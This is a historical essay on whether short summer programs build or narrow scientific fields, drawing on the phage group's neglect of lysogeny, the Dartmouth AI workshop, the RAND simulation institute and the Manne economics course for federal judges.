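Delbrück then worked on the subject himself. In 1951 he and Jean Weigle, a physicist from Geneva who had come to his laboratory, published on lambda, a phage that responded to ultraviolet light as Lwoff's did. Weigle's enthusiasm led many others to choose lambda over virulent phages, one of them recalled in a tribute to Hershey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By 1957 Delbrück was supervising Lillian Elizabeth Bertani's doctoral thesis, *Studies on the Establishment of Lysogeny by Bacteriophage P2*, on how a temperate phage becomes established in its host. The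 taste Delbrück passed on evidently included a willingness to drop a position when the evidence went against it.

### How much time the field lost

Half a century later, the geneticist Giuseppe Bertani, who worked on temperate phages himself, weighed the benefits and harms of the standard phages in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* (Bertani, 2004). He argues that carefully restricting materials, techniques and terms helps different laboratories and generations of scientists work together, but that restriction carried to excess will "stifle developments in new areas and defer some discoveries". Researchers could not learn about lysogeny, "where infection meets heredity", from the T phages. Bertani describes his article as a personal view, not a critical history, and does not say how long discoveries were deferred.

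The length depends on which two events one compares:

| From | To | Interval | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wollmans' lysozyme experiments, 1930s | Lwoff and Gutmann's results, autumn 1949 | At least 10 years | General disbelief, the war, the Wollmans' deaths |
| Eugène Wollman's plan to follow single cells, by 1943 | The same | About 6 years | His arrest and death; Lwoff's other work |
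| First phage course, 1945 | Delbrück's group accepts lysogeny in print, 1950 | About 5 years | Little decisive evidence before 1949 |
| Lwoff and Gutmann's results, autumn 1949 | The same | A year at most | Ordinary time to publish |

The course and its customs can account for at most about five years of the delay, since the earlier losses came before the course existed. The real figure is probably lower, because even an interested phage group would have needed a year or two to learn to handle single bacteria, and it might not have thought of doing so. But Wollman had thought of it by 1943, and the equipment existed. A delay of two to four years seems a fair guess.

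A delay of a few years can matter if a lot of other work depends on the result. Lwoff (1987), looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* on his 1953 review of lysogeny, called the activation of a prophage the first example of switching on a latent group of genes, which biologists later named an operon. A lysogenic bacterium has a full set of phage genes but does not use them until something like ultraviolet light activates them, so it was a very clear example of the problem of gene regulation. François Jacob joined Lwoff's laboratory in 1950 and wrote his doctoral thesis on lysogeny. He later worked with Jacques Monod, who was studying why bacteria make certain enzymes only when they can use them. In 1961 the two explained both cases by a molecule that keeps a group of genes turned off.

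Monod's work on enzymes might have led to the same idea without prophage, though probably more slowly. Lwoff also proposed in 1953 that cancer-causing agents might work by activating a dormant gene in the cell. He remarked in 1987 that he had never seen anyone quote this hypothesis, although by then the discovery of cancer genes, called oncogenes, had made it seem fairly plausible.

### Restriction or blind spot?

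The treaty was a deliberate restriction, whereas the phage group rejected lysogeny because they thought reports of it were mistaken. Lysogeny certainly mattered to the group's own aims, because a prophage replicates as part of its host's chromosome. The evidence that shared training kept them from taking it seriously is weaker. They had learned that phages attach to a cell, multiply and burst it, so a dormant phage looked to them like a contaminated culture. But bacteriologists with quite different training had been saying much the same since the 1920s.

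The restriction on materials probably kept at least Delbrück from recognizing lysogeny for a few years. He already doubted it, and because he and his colleagues worked only on virulent phages, they never saw anything in their own experiments that would correct him. This is a milder claim than that the course taught people not to see lysogeny. The danger is also easy to miss, because a restriction adopted for good reasons can protect an unrelated mistaken belief.

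### A biochemist's complaint

Biochemists had a different objection, about which methods the phage group respected. Seymour Cohen, who had taken the course, read the 1950 guide before publication and complained that it gave too little weight to biochemistry and so misjudged the state of the field. In his foreword, Delbrück reported the complaint, wrote that the guide's authors did not accept it, and recommended Cohen's review article as a complement.

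Cohen had a point, because the guide describes the inside of an infected cell as something "which only genetics has tried to probe", although he had spent years studying its chemistry. The guide also reports that phages consist of protein and a great deal of DNA, then says that comparing the chemistry of different phages in detail would mean little. But its reading list has half a dozen entries under Cohen's name, so the argument was about emphasis.

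Cohen (1975) returned to the subject 25 years later in *The Origins of Molecular Biology*, his review of a history of the discovery of DNA's structure. He criticized the three laboratories, in London, Cambridge and California, that had competed to find the structure. DNA contains four bases, and by 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had published measurements showing that adenine matches thymine in amount and guanine matches cytosine, as expected if the bases come in pairs. Pairing is the key to the double helix, yet all three laboratories either had not heard of these measurements or disregarded them. Cohen thought this "specialization and intellectual isolation" had led to two years of fumbling. He had himself reported a related equality in phage DNA in 1946.

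Watson connects the two complaints. He was one of the nine authors who turned down Cohen's criticism in 1950, and he then went to Cambridge and tried to solve the structure of DNA without first learning its chemistry. Francis Crick, the London laboratory and Linus Pauling's laboratory in California made the same omission, though they had several kinds of training and none had come up through the phage group. Watson's summers at Cold Spring Harbor can therefore explain only a small part of his neglect of chemistry. Cohen himself blamed habits of thought in general more than any one school, and he credited phage biochemistry with preparing Watson and many others to accept DNA as the genetic material.

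Cohen's own career is also evidence against strong homogenization. He took the course and used its standard phages, but he remained a biochemist who thought the group's leaders were wrong about what mattered.

### Was the restriction worth it?

Defenders of the phage group can reply that the restriction produced more than it delayed. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Lwoff said Delbrück had profoundly influenced virology and molecular biology through his logic, his rigor and his choice of followers. He had little reason to flatter the group, since he had made his name partly by studying what it left out.

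The Paris group also needed a result from a virulent phage to complete its own explanation. By 1952 Élie Wollman had listed four possible models of the prophage. That year Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that T2 needs only its DNA to reproduce inside a bacterium. If DNA alone could do that, a prophage did not have to be a whole particle inside the cell, and Lwoff came to favor the model in which it is a piece of genetic material attached to the bacterial chromosome. Virulent phages were probably also the better place to begin, because every infected cell has the same fate. That makes a growth curve much easier to interpret than one from a temperate phage, which kills some cells and lies dormant in others.

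A second reply is that outsiders filled the gap within a few years. They did, but they worked at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, a second center of phage research that owed little to the first. Researchers there had been arguing about lysogeny for a quarter of a century, and they had their own bacterium, their own methods and a leader whose scientific taste came from another branch of biology.

Researchers in Paris had their own blind spots. Many took for granted that organisms can inherit characteristics their parents acquired. Bordet thought of heredity as a continuing state of the whole cell, and Lwoff later said this kept Bordet from imagining that a hereditary property might depend on a particular structure. American geneticists were much less likely to make that mistake. After 1949 people traveled in both directions between Pasadena and Paris, and researchers at each center could correct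 those at the other.

This reply is therefore less reassuring in general. The Wollmans' line of research survived their murder because Lwoff, a close friend, happened to have finished his work on protozoa and wanted to prove them right. If he had chosen another problem in 1949, the phage group might have gone on disbelieving in lysogeny for some time. Fields often recover from a narrow taste, but only if people elsewhere have the money and stubbornness to keep working on what the majority dismisses.

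### Feynman diagrams and the limits of uniformity

The narrowing view also assumes that people who learn the same thing in the same place will go on to think alike. The historian David Kaiser describes a counterexample in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005).

A Feynman diagram is a line drawing of particles meeting and exchanging other particles. Richard Feynman introduced these drawings in 1948 to keep track of long calculations about electrons and light. Each diagram stands for one term in a sum, and every additional exchange of light makes the term roughly 137 times smaller, so a physicist can calculate the few simplest diagrams and ignore the rest. Hardly anyone could follow Feynman's first presentation. The method spread largely through Freeman Dyson, who worked out explicit rules for it and coached the other young physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They soon left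 for jobs at universities around the country and taught the diagrams to their students.

Physicists' uses of the diagrams diverged almost from the start, although one small group with one teacher and one technique would seem likely to produce uniformity. Feynman thought of the diagrams as pictures of what particles do, while Dyson treated them as bookkeeping for equations. Many physicists then applied them to the forces inside the atomic nucleus, where the terms do not shrink, so the original method of calculation fails. They kept drawing the diagrams and found other uses for them. At Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew used them in a program meant to replace the theory from which Dyson had derived them.

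The physicists at the Institute usually stayed for a year or two, much longer than Delbrück's phage students. If shared training alone made people uniform, the physicists should have been more alike. One difference is that they took a tool to departments that already had their own problems and experimental data, and nobody had asked them to study only certain particles. The phage workers shared a tool too, but they also shared a yearly meeting place, a leader whose skepticism they took seriously, and a set of materials that included the seven phages they were asked to work on.

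Kaiser's account supports part of the narrowing view. Within a department, students tended to draw and use the diagrams as their teachers did, much as students at Cold Spring Harbor picked up their teachers' taste. But physics had many teachers in many places, so the field became more varied while each local group stayed fairly uniform.

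## The view that short programs get credit due to other causes

People who praise short programs for building fields and people who blame them for narrowing fields agree that the programs make a difference. The Dartmouth summer of 1956 is a good case for questioning this. It is probably more famous than the phage course, but its direct results were much smaller. Its chief organizer, John McCarthy, had doubts about its reputation. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he gave his opinion of how far the summer was the beginning of AI and warned that he was relying on memory.

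### Eight weeks at Dartmouth

The organizers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They thought that computers in 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory for some of the brain's higher functions, but in their proposal they said the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If they were right, it made sense for a few able people to spend a summer thinking hard about the problem.

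McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to cover two months. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's Robert Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble" on a subject that was still hard to grasp. McCarthy recalled that the money came in December, when most of the people he wanted already had firm plans for the summer. He did not think the group spent all of it.

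| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $13,500 for two months | $7,500 for five weeks |
| People staying throughout | 6 | 3 |
| Joint work | A program that forms concepts and generalizations | None |
| Report on the summer | One, drawing on Ray Solomonoff's notebooks | None |
| Talks at an engineering symposium that September | Several | 2 papers |

Two of the six people due to stay all summer never came. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the organizers, was so busy with a new computer that he sent a student, Trenchard More, for three weeks in his place. More took attendance and recorded the same four people throughout the fifth week.

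On August 7 McCarthy asked the group about working together on chess. Grace Solomonoff reproduces Ray Solomonoff's notes on the reactions. Marvin Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own idea, a program that would prove theorems in geometry. Arthur Samuel thought checkers would do as well. Rochester would go along if nobody had anything better. No joint project resulted, and Ray Solomonoff privately summed up the summer as one that "wasn't very suggestive". He listed only a few gains from it, including an idea of how poor most thinking in the field was.

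McCarthy's recollection matches these notes. He wrote that people who already worked on AI mostly carried on as before, and that people who mainly worked on other problems did not take up AI. The second point weakens the field-building view more, because the phage course was best at recruiting newcomers. McCarthy's account is also more credible because he had good reason to remember his own summer program more favorably.

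He could recall two direct scientific results. Rochester liked Minsky's geometry idea and gave it to a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, who had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy learned list processing from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their programmer J. C. Shaw. List processing stores information as chains of items that a program can rearrange as it runs, and it became the basis of McCarthy's programming language Lisp.

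Grace Solomonoff adds a third. Ray Solomonoff asked McCarthy how a machine could continue a long sequence of symbols that described events in the world. The next day, McCarthy asked him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that was printing out his sequence. Wouldn't he bet that the next symbol it printed would be right? Ray later developed a theory of prediction that gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce the data.

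These effects are real, and the last two were important. But each came from a conversation between two or three people, which could have happened at any good conference. McCarthy thought the direct results were meager, though perhaps no more meager than those of many conferences.

### What was already under way

Much of what people associate with Dartmouth was in progress before anyone arrived. The most impressive work shown there was Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* dates its conception to December 1955 and describes the program as "usually thought of as the birth of artificial intelligence". That gives AI a rival birth date half a year before Dartmouth. McCarthy dated the first continuous work on AI even earlier, to Newell and Simon in 1954.

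The organizers had also met before the Dartmouth summer. McCarthy and Minsky both spent the summer of 1952 working on machine intelligence at Bell Laboratories, in the group of Claude Shannon, another of the four organizers. In March 1955 an engineering convention in New York held a panel on designing machines to simulate the brain. History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* lists Rochester among the four speakers and Minsky among those invited to question them.

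Newell and Simon were the exception. McCarthy could not remember whether he had heard of them when he first planned the summer, and he met them while recruiting for it. If he hadn't met them, Lisp might have taken a different form. That possible influence on Lisp is a respectable result for $7,500, but it falls well short of founding a field.

### A name that kept its distance from Wiener

The summer's most lasting product was its title. In 1955 many people who wanted to build thinking machines called their work cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. A typical cybernetic machine was the homeostat, built by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. It had four connected units with magnetic needles, and when a needle swung too far, the machine rewired itself until all four settled again.

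McCarthy thought cybernetics concentrated too much on this kind of analog feedback. Grace Solomonoff reports that he also avoided the name because using it would have meant either accepting the assertive Wiener as a guru or arguing with him.

McCarthy and Shannon had recently been collecting papers for a book. Shannon did not want to seem arrogant and ruled out any title that hinted at machine intelligence, so they called it *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers that came in seemed pedestrian to McCarthy, and he blamed the modest title. For the summer project, he wanted a title that would "nail the flag to the mast".

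Cyberneticists came despite the new name. Ashby gave a talk on the homeostat. Warren McCulloch, who had helped start the mathematical study of networks of neurons, also came. Wiener is on More's list of people who attended or might have, but not on Ray Solomonoff's list of attendees.

The historian Ronald Kline studies these relationships in the most detail in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), which uses unpublished archives to trace the conference's origins and the ties between the three subjects. Grace Solomonoff cites his article for the dismissal of the summer as mythology, and also for the more substantial claim that the summer marked a turn from modeling the brain to manipulating symbols. If that claim is right, Dartmouth did change the field by narrowing it.

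### Did neural networks lose at Dartmouth?

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right answers to a set of examples. In symbolic AI, a programmer instead writes explicit rules for manipulating symbols, as Newell and Simon did for the Logic Theorist. Symbolic AI dominated in the 1970s and most of the 1980s, and the question is whether its dominance began in 1956.

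Minsky is the best evidence that the Dartmouth workshop changed its participants' research. He had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks, and in a memorial tribute to Ray Solomonoff, a lifelong friend, he recalled that Solomonoff's ideas about symbols "completely replaced my older approach". Because this was a tribute, he may have given Solomonoff too much credit. He had earlier told an interviewer that he accepted the Logic Theorist so casually because he had already sketched his geometry machine and simulated it by hand in about an hour. Both accounts involve ideas he worked on at Dartmouth, and in either case he left neural networks at about that time.

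Minsky was also an influential convert. He, McCarthy, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centers of AI research, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. According to *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, Newell later said that the four had defined AI around symbols rather than rival approaches such as neural networks.

But the rest of the field was slow to follow. The Dartmouth proposal had listed neural networks among its topics, and one of the two papers at the September symposium, by Rochester and colleagues, was about simulating groups of neurons. In 1958 Newell and Simon's own institute at RAND discussed "self-organization of random nerve nets". Cardon, Cointet and Mazières write in *Neurons spike back* that the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracized neural network research. Yet their citation counts, as reported in *Conjoined Twins*, show that neural network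 research was more prominent than symbolic research through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell far behind only in the 1970s and 1980s.

Several accounts place the turning point in the 1960s. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, tells it as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*. Two sisters, one natural and one artificial, get on well until the early 1960s, when a rich new lord called DARPA arrives and the artificial sister wants his money. She sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister. Their weapon is *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had championed.

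Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, dates the defeat of neural networks to the late 1960s and their return to the late 1980s. Between those dates, the official account among AI researchers was that the approach had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this account was a product of symbolic AI's rise as an institution with its own authorities and its own way of allocating resources. At the time, researchers could reasonably interpret the evidence in more than one way.

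*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ARPA, as DARPA was then called, may have spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to laboratories at MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review. The leaders of both laboratories had already chosen symbolic AI. Military funding did not favor that approach in general, since the Navy had paid for Rosenblatt's work on perceptrons.

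Dartmouth probably contributed to Minsky's change of mind about neural networks, which he later did a lot to discredit. But his book came out thirteen years after that summer, and without the laboratories and the money, his change of mind might have remained a personal preference. Neural networks were discredited mostly because of what happened in the 1960s.

### The summer that passed on a practice

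Newell, Simon and Minsky were together again two years later at RAND, this time as teachers. Newell and Simon wrote that they had chosen the students, 17 psychologists and 3 sociologists, from "a very much larger group of able applicants". About three quarters of the students came a week early to learn the elements of programming. All the students then studied existing programs, including the Logic Theorist, and the language that Newell, Simon and Shaw had developed for writing them.

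By the end of the first week, nearly all the students had decided to write psychologically interesting programs of their own and run them on RAND's computer before going home. The staff privately thought this unrealistic, because graduate students usually needed a semester to learn that much. The students split into about half a dozen teams and worked late. At one o'clock one morning in the final week, about a third of them were still there.

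Ward Edwards and Edmund Klemmer finished first, with a program that imitated how people predict which of two events will come next. Another pair got the computer to compose a grammatical English sentence. Several teams ran out of time and went home with a promise that they could finish debugging by mail. Most participants thought they could keep using the techniques on their own campuses if they had a good manual and a little help.

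In SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck compares what the participants and staff published before and after the institute, and finds that nearly half of them noticeably changed topic or method. Robert Abelson had worked on the statistics of learning and measurement, but by 1961 he had started a project that led to simulations of belief systems and presidential elections. Bert Green moved from similar statistical work to computer models of thinking, wrote a book on computers in behavioral science, and later joined Simon's department. George Miller, a staff member, published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* with two colleagues in 1960, and many psychologists took it as the model for their field in the following decade.

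The other half largely continued the same kind of work, but with a better knowledge of computers. Heyck points out that some of those who changed would probably have done so anyway, since they were interested enough to apply. The many rejected applicants would make a useful comparison, but he does not follow their careers.

Heyck also gives the institute part of the credit for the spread of modeling across the social sciences. Before 1950, fewer than 7% of the articles he sampled from leading journals even used the word "model". By 1960 about 25% did some modeling. His breakdown by journal makes the institute's share of that rise look small:

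| Journal | Articles that used modeling, 1960 | Institute students from the field |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Review* | 18% | 17 |
| *American Journal of Sociology* | 18% | 3 |
| *American Anthropologist* | 25% | 0 |
| *American Economic Review* | 36% | 0 |
| *American Political Science Review* | 48% | 0 |

The two fields that sent students had the lowest figures. About ten years later psychology was still at 31%, while the other four fields had passed 60%. Two years is a short time for a course to affect what a journal publishes, and modeling is a much broader category than the computer simulation the students had learned. So the institute could have changed its students' work without affecting these totals much, but something else must have driven the general trend.

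Money and timing are the most obvious other causes. The Ford Foundation paid for the committee behind the institute, and RAND supplied the rooms, the computer and much of the staff. By 1958 some 70 campuses already had a computer good enough for this work, so students could continue it when they went home. Five years earlier, many of them would have had no computer to program. Heyck himself writes that "the time was right". But the institute's staff also helped bring in later money. Green, Miller, Simon and Carl Hovland all had important roles in persuading the National Institute of Mental Health to pay for computers for psychologists in the 1960s.

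A program's fame is apparently a poor guide to how much it taught people. The RAND students went home able to do something most of them could not do a month earlier, but the RAND institute is known mainly to historians. People left Dartmouth with some new ideas and a name for the subject, and the name made Dartmouth famous.

### Programs that founded nothing

A program's fame is also poor evidence that it mattered, because people forget the programs that came to nothing. Every field must have had a first meeting, which its members can always call the beginning. Suppose organizers hold summer programs on 100 new subjects and hold none on another 100, and 10 subjects in each group grow into fields. The programs then made no difference to how many fields formed. But historians of the 10 fields that had programs will each find a founding summer, and nobody will write about the other 90 programs.

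To correct for this, one would need a list of failed programs, but organizers rarely commemorate failures. Delbrück's *Phycomyces* workshops are on record mainly because he was already famous for his work on phage. The history of thinking machines has a few other examples. In the 1940s, a group that included the mathematician John von Neumann tried to charter a "Teleological Society" to explore the idea that organisms and machines are equivalent. The society never got going, and its supporters regrouped under the name of cybernetics. The 1955 panel in New York brought together some of the same people as Dartmouth, on nearly the same subject, but few people would say it founded a field. A 1958 symposium on the "Mechanization of Thought Processes" stimulated British research, but the field adopted McCarthy's term instead.

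The people who tell origin stories often have a stake in them. Dartmouth has held an anniversary conference to celebrate its summer project. The Rockefeller Archive Center writes that the seeds the Rockefeller Foundation planted were "crucial to many later advances". It describes the project as a five-week gathering, the length the foundation agreed to fund, but Ray Solomonoff's notes show that it lasted about eight weeks.

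Olazaran describes a more general process in which the losers of a scientific controversy find it harder and harder to show that their position was ever plausible, and people soon forget that there was a controversy. The official history of neural networks fits this well. AI researchers rewrote it after the approach revived in the late 1980s because different people had won, even though the evidence from the 1960s was the same.

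Sociologists who study new scientific groups usually treat a meeting as one factor among several. In 1972 Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins compared a number of unusually close-knit groups, including the phage workers, and emphasized the importance of recognized intellectual and organizational leaders and a place that served as a center. The Dartmouth participants had an organizer, but they scattered in August without having agreed on a leader or a method. In Mullins's four-stage model, they look more like a loose network than a cluster. Clusters formed later at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

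Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a broader theory of scientific and intellectual movements in 2005. They argue that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas of their time. It is more likely to succeed if it has jobs and money, places for potential members to meet, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to outsiders. A summer program mainly supplies a place to meet, and without the jobs and money its participants may have nothing to join afterwards. AI had all of these by the mid-1960s. Dartmouth supplied a place to meet for one summer, and the name its organizers chose helped present the field to outsiders.

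### What a name and a guest list can do

A defender of Dartmouth can reply that the name mattered. McCarthy argued this himself, right after conceding that the summer had produced little science. In the spring of 1958 he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, and Wiesner received them "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare". McCarthy thought the summer had helped by naming the subject and bringing it to engineers' attention. *Conjoined Twins* also describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support and standing. The brand absorbed some existing research on neural networks and automata.

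The choice of participants was valuable too. In the first decade of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, four of the eleven winners had been at Dartmouth. AI's main international conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and six of the nine people who gave invited papers were Dartmouth participants, their former students, or a student of one of those students. A newcomer to AI in the 1970s would have had trouble avoiding the Dartmouth participants' influence.

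The later success of the Dartmouth workshop's attendees is partly a selection effect. McCarthy and his colleagues invited people who were already doing the most promising work on thinking machines, and they would probably have won awards and trained students without the workshop.

Newell and Simon's work offers a rough test of how much the name "artificial intelligence" mattered. For some years they called their work "complex information processing" instead, and they still built one of the three leading centers. McCarthy's remark that the organizations slowest to accept the name "didn't contribute much to the subject" is therefore hard to reconcile with his own account of Newell and Simon. However, their university, Carnegie Mellon, at first received far less from ARPA than MIT and Stanford, where Minsky and McCarthy did use the name. The name may have helped attract money, but the difference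 may also reflect the disproportionate share of military research money that MIT and Stanford received in general. J. C. R. Licklider, the ARPA official in charge, had also been on the MIT faculty.

The name "artificial intelligence" probably helped McCarthy and Minsky get their laboratory sooner, and the laboratory trained people for decades. A program can therefore influence a field through its title and contacts even if the participants learn little from one another. This kind of influence requires a willing funder, and it doesn't determine which methods the field uses. McCarthy chose the name to distinguish his subject from cybernetics, but people now use it almost exclusively for neural networks, which cybernetics had studied first.

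## Whether a few weeks change what people do and whom they work with

In the histories of phage research, chip design and AI, we can't separate a program's effect on people from the interest that brought them to it. Heyck's before-and-after comparison for the RAND institute has the same problem. Economists have since made better comparisons for a few short programs and scientific meetings. None of those programs or meetings was meant to start a new science, and most were shorter than the phage course.

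### Telling training from selection

Suppose 200 people apply to a summer school on coral reefs that has 100 places, and five years later 40 of the 100 participants are doing research on reefs. If the organizers chose the keenest applicants, most of the 40 might have gone into reef research anyway. If the organizers chose by lottery, the 100 who lost were just as keen on average, and their careers show what would have happened without the school. If 25 of them also work on reefs, the school added about 15 reef researchers.

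A lottery is valuable because, on average, it evens out traits that nobody thought to measure, such as ambition. But with 100 people in each group, luck alone could still shift that 15 by a dozen or so in either direction, and with 15 people in each group the comparison would be nearly worthless. Researchers also have to trace everyone, including people who left the field. A survey of a program's own alumni has no comparison group, and the alumni who reply may be the ones it helped most.

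Most programs want to pick their participants and won't hold a lottery. The usual substitute is to compare changes, a method economists call difference in differences:

effect = (change among participants) − (change in the comparison group)

If the participants' output on reefs rises from 20 papers a year to 80, while a comparison group's rises from 20 to 60, researchers attribute 20 of the 60 extra papers to the school. Lasting differences between the groups, such as talent, cancel out. But people who apply because their interest is growing would have increased their output more anyway, so the comparison group needs to have been on the same trend. Researchers check this by comparing how the two groups' output changed in the years before the program.

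### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

The best evidence from comparing changes comes from Ash and colleagues' study of the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Henry Manne, an early leader of the law and economics movement, started the institute in 1976 to teach judges to weigh the costs and benefits of legal rules. Under this approach, for example, a landowner is negligent if a $1,000 fence would have prevented a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury, because the expected loss of $2,000 exceeds the price of the fence.

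The early classes lasted three weeks and the later ones at least two. Each had about twenty judges, according to a 2022 draft by Ash and colleagues. A *New York Times* reporter described six-day weeks, with sessions that began at 9 a.m. and sometimes ended at 10 p.m. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, Paul Samuelson and Armen Alchian, whom *Fortune* quoted as saying, "I'm trying to change your view of the world." Manne's center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Much of its money came from corporations and pro-business foundations.

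Manne let any federal judge apply and admitted them in order of application, because he did not want to be accused of recruiting judges in whom his donors had an interest. From 1977 until the late 1980s he had more applicants than places, so judges who applied late had to wait for another session. The year a judge attended was therefore partly a matter of chance.

Ash and colleagues used this accident to measure how each judge's decisions changed after the course, compared with judges on the same court who attended in other years. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges had already been writing and voting differently from those who did attend. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend than Democratic ones, but party did not predict the year they went, although older judges tended to go earlier. Courts also assign most cases at random, so a change in a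 judge's rulings was unlikely to come from a different mix of cases.

### What changed after the course

Ash and colleagues measured the language of appeals court opinions with software that learns which words appear in similar contexts. They scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary came to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". They also recorded how appeals judges voted in cases involving federal labor agencies or the Environmental Protection Agency, and whether trial judges sent convicted defendants to prison. For a smaller sample of appeals, they had other researchers' ratings of each vote as liberal or conservative.

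| Outcome | Change within about five or six years of the course | Change over all available years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations | No clear change |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 16 percentage points | Up 17 points |
| Conservative votes in labor and regulation cases | Up 30 points | No clear change |
| Conservative votes in other cases | No clear change | No clear change |
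| Prison for convicted defendants | Up 6 points | Up 5 points |

The judges started using the vocabulary of economics soon after the course, but the effect was clear for only about three years. It was larger before 1987, when economics was still new to most judges, and more than twice as large on courts where few colleagues had attended. It disappeared when Ash and colleagues expanded the comparison to include judges who never attended. They think these judges were learning the same ideas elsewhere, for instance from law schools and recently trained clerks. Antonin Scalia never took the course but used economic reasoning in a well-known opinion on car safety standards. The course probably gave its students a head start of a few years in using economic vocabulary, roughly what a skeptic about short programs would predict.

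The judges also picked up concepts more than methods. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended two of Manne's seminars, thanked him for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". But the judges' opinions contained no more statistical language after the course than before, and perhaps less.

The change in votes on regulation lasted longer but is less certain than it looks. Its size could plausibly be anything from 3 to 29 points. In the three years before the course, judges who later attended were already moving toward voting against the agencies, which could mean that some applied because their views were changing. This drift disappears in several other versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out such self-selection. The result also depends on giving every judge the same weight in every year. If every case counts equally instead, the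 effect falls to about zero. Ash and colleagues attribute this partly to heavier caseloads in later years, when the course had less influence.

The sentencing result appears under either weighting. It remains, at about 4 points, when the comparison includes judges who never attended, although one statistical test could not rule out an uneven trend before the course. This is the most interesting result for the question of research taste, because Manne's curriculum did not emphasize criminal law. The judges seem to have learned a general way of thinking about incentives and applied it to sentencing. The same economics could have led a judge to conclude that prison places too great a burden on taxpayers and families, but on average the trained judges became harsher.

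Prison became about 5 percentage points more likely for drug crimes and 8 points more likely for other crimes. The 3-point difference is small enough to be chance, but Ash and colleagues suggest an appealing explanation. Friedman always began his lectures with the case for legalizing recreational drugs.

The course probably had a modest effect on the courts as a whole. Ash and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that attending made judges 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in labor and regulation cases. About 40% of appeals judges attended, so the course would account for 2 points (0.4 × 5) of a 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, or a tenth of the rise. This is a rough guess, because the 5-point estimate is not clearly different from zero. In a 2019 draft, Ash and colleagues had put the course's share of the rise at 28 to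 42%.

### Did the judges become more alike?

A program can change people's average behavior without making them more alike. Suppose three judges vote against regulators in 40%, 50% and 60% of cases. If a course adds 16 points to each, they end up at 56%, 66% and 76%, and differ as much as before. If the course instead takes them to 65%, 66% and 67%, the average rises by the same 16 points, but the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 20 points to 2. Ash and colleagues report averages and do not test whether judges of different backgrounds converged, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

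One judge's recollection suggests that some differences survived. Robert Carter, who regarded himself as a social progressive, thought all the economists present had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he credited Manne with teaching him to measure the cost of a social good against the gain. He adopted part of the economists' approach without their politics, much as Seymour Cohen took the phage course and remained a biochemist.

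Among Republican appointees, judges who had taken the course were about 9 percentage points more likely to belong to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, than judges who had not, while among Democratic appointees they were slightly less likely. This comparison includes judges who never attended, so existing differences between attendees and other judges could explain much of the gap.

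The judges could also have become more alike if the ideas had spread to colleagues who never took the course. Appeals judges decide cases in panels of three, so they have many chances to influence one another. In 1981 Irving Kaufman, who had not attended, wrote an antitrust opinion with a long explanation of marginal cost. One of the other two judges on that panel had taken the course in 1979.

In their 2019 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that untrained judges generally used more economics language after sitting with a trained colleague. They no longer make this claim. For the published version, they tested whether judges wrote differently when more of their colleagues had attended the training, and found little evidence that they did. They also found no evidence of an effect within panels. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

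If the ideas did stay only with the people who took the course, a program that trains half of a profession could leave it more divided. Narrowing a whole field would then require either training nearly everyone or putting the graduates in charge of hiring and funding.

### From judges to researchers

In some ways, judges should be harder for a short course to influence than students are. They are established professionals with jobs for life, and some were over 60 when they attended, so they have little reason to please their teachers. A student who hopes to be hired by an instructor has more reason to adopt the instructor's taste. If two weeks can change a judge's rulings, three months under a mentor probably have some effect on someone choosing a first research project.

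But economics was new to many of the judges, and the course's effect on their language shrank as the subject became familiar. People who apply to a research program have often read the organizers' work already, so a course may have less to teach them. Manne's center also mailed the judges material after the two-week course and invited them to further courses, and Ash and colleagues can't separate the effect of that follow-up from that of the original course.

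The largest difference between judges and researchers is that judges don't choose their cases. The study shows how a course changed people's answers to questions someone else had asked, whereas setting a research agenda is largely deciding which questions to ask. That freedom could make training matter more, but it could also make it matter less, because a researcher who dislikes what the course taught can work on something else.

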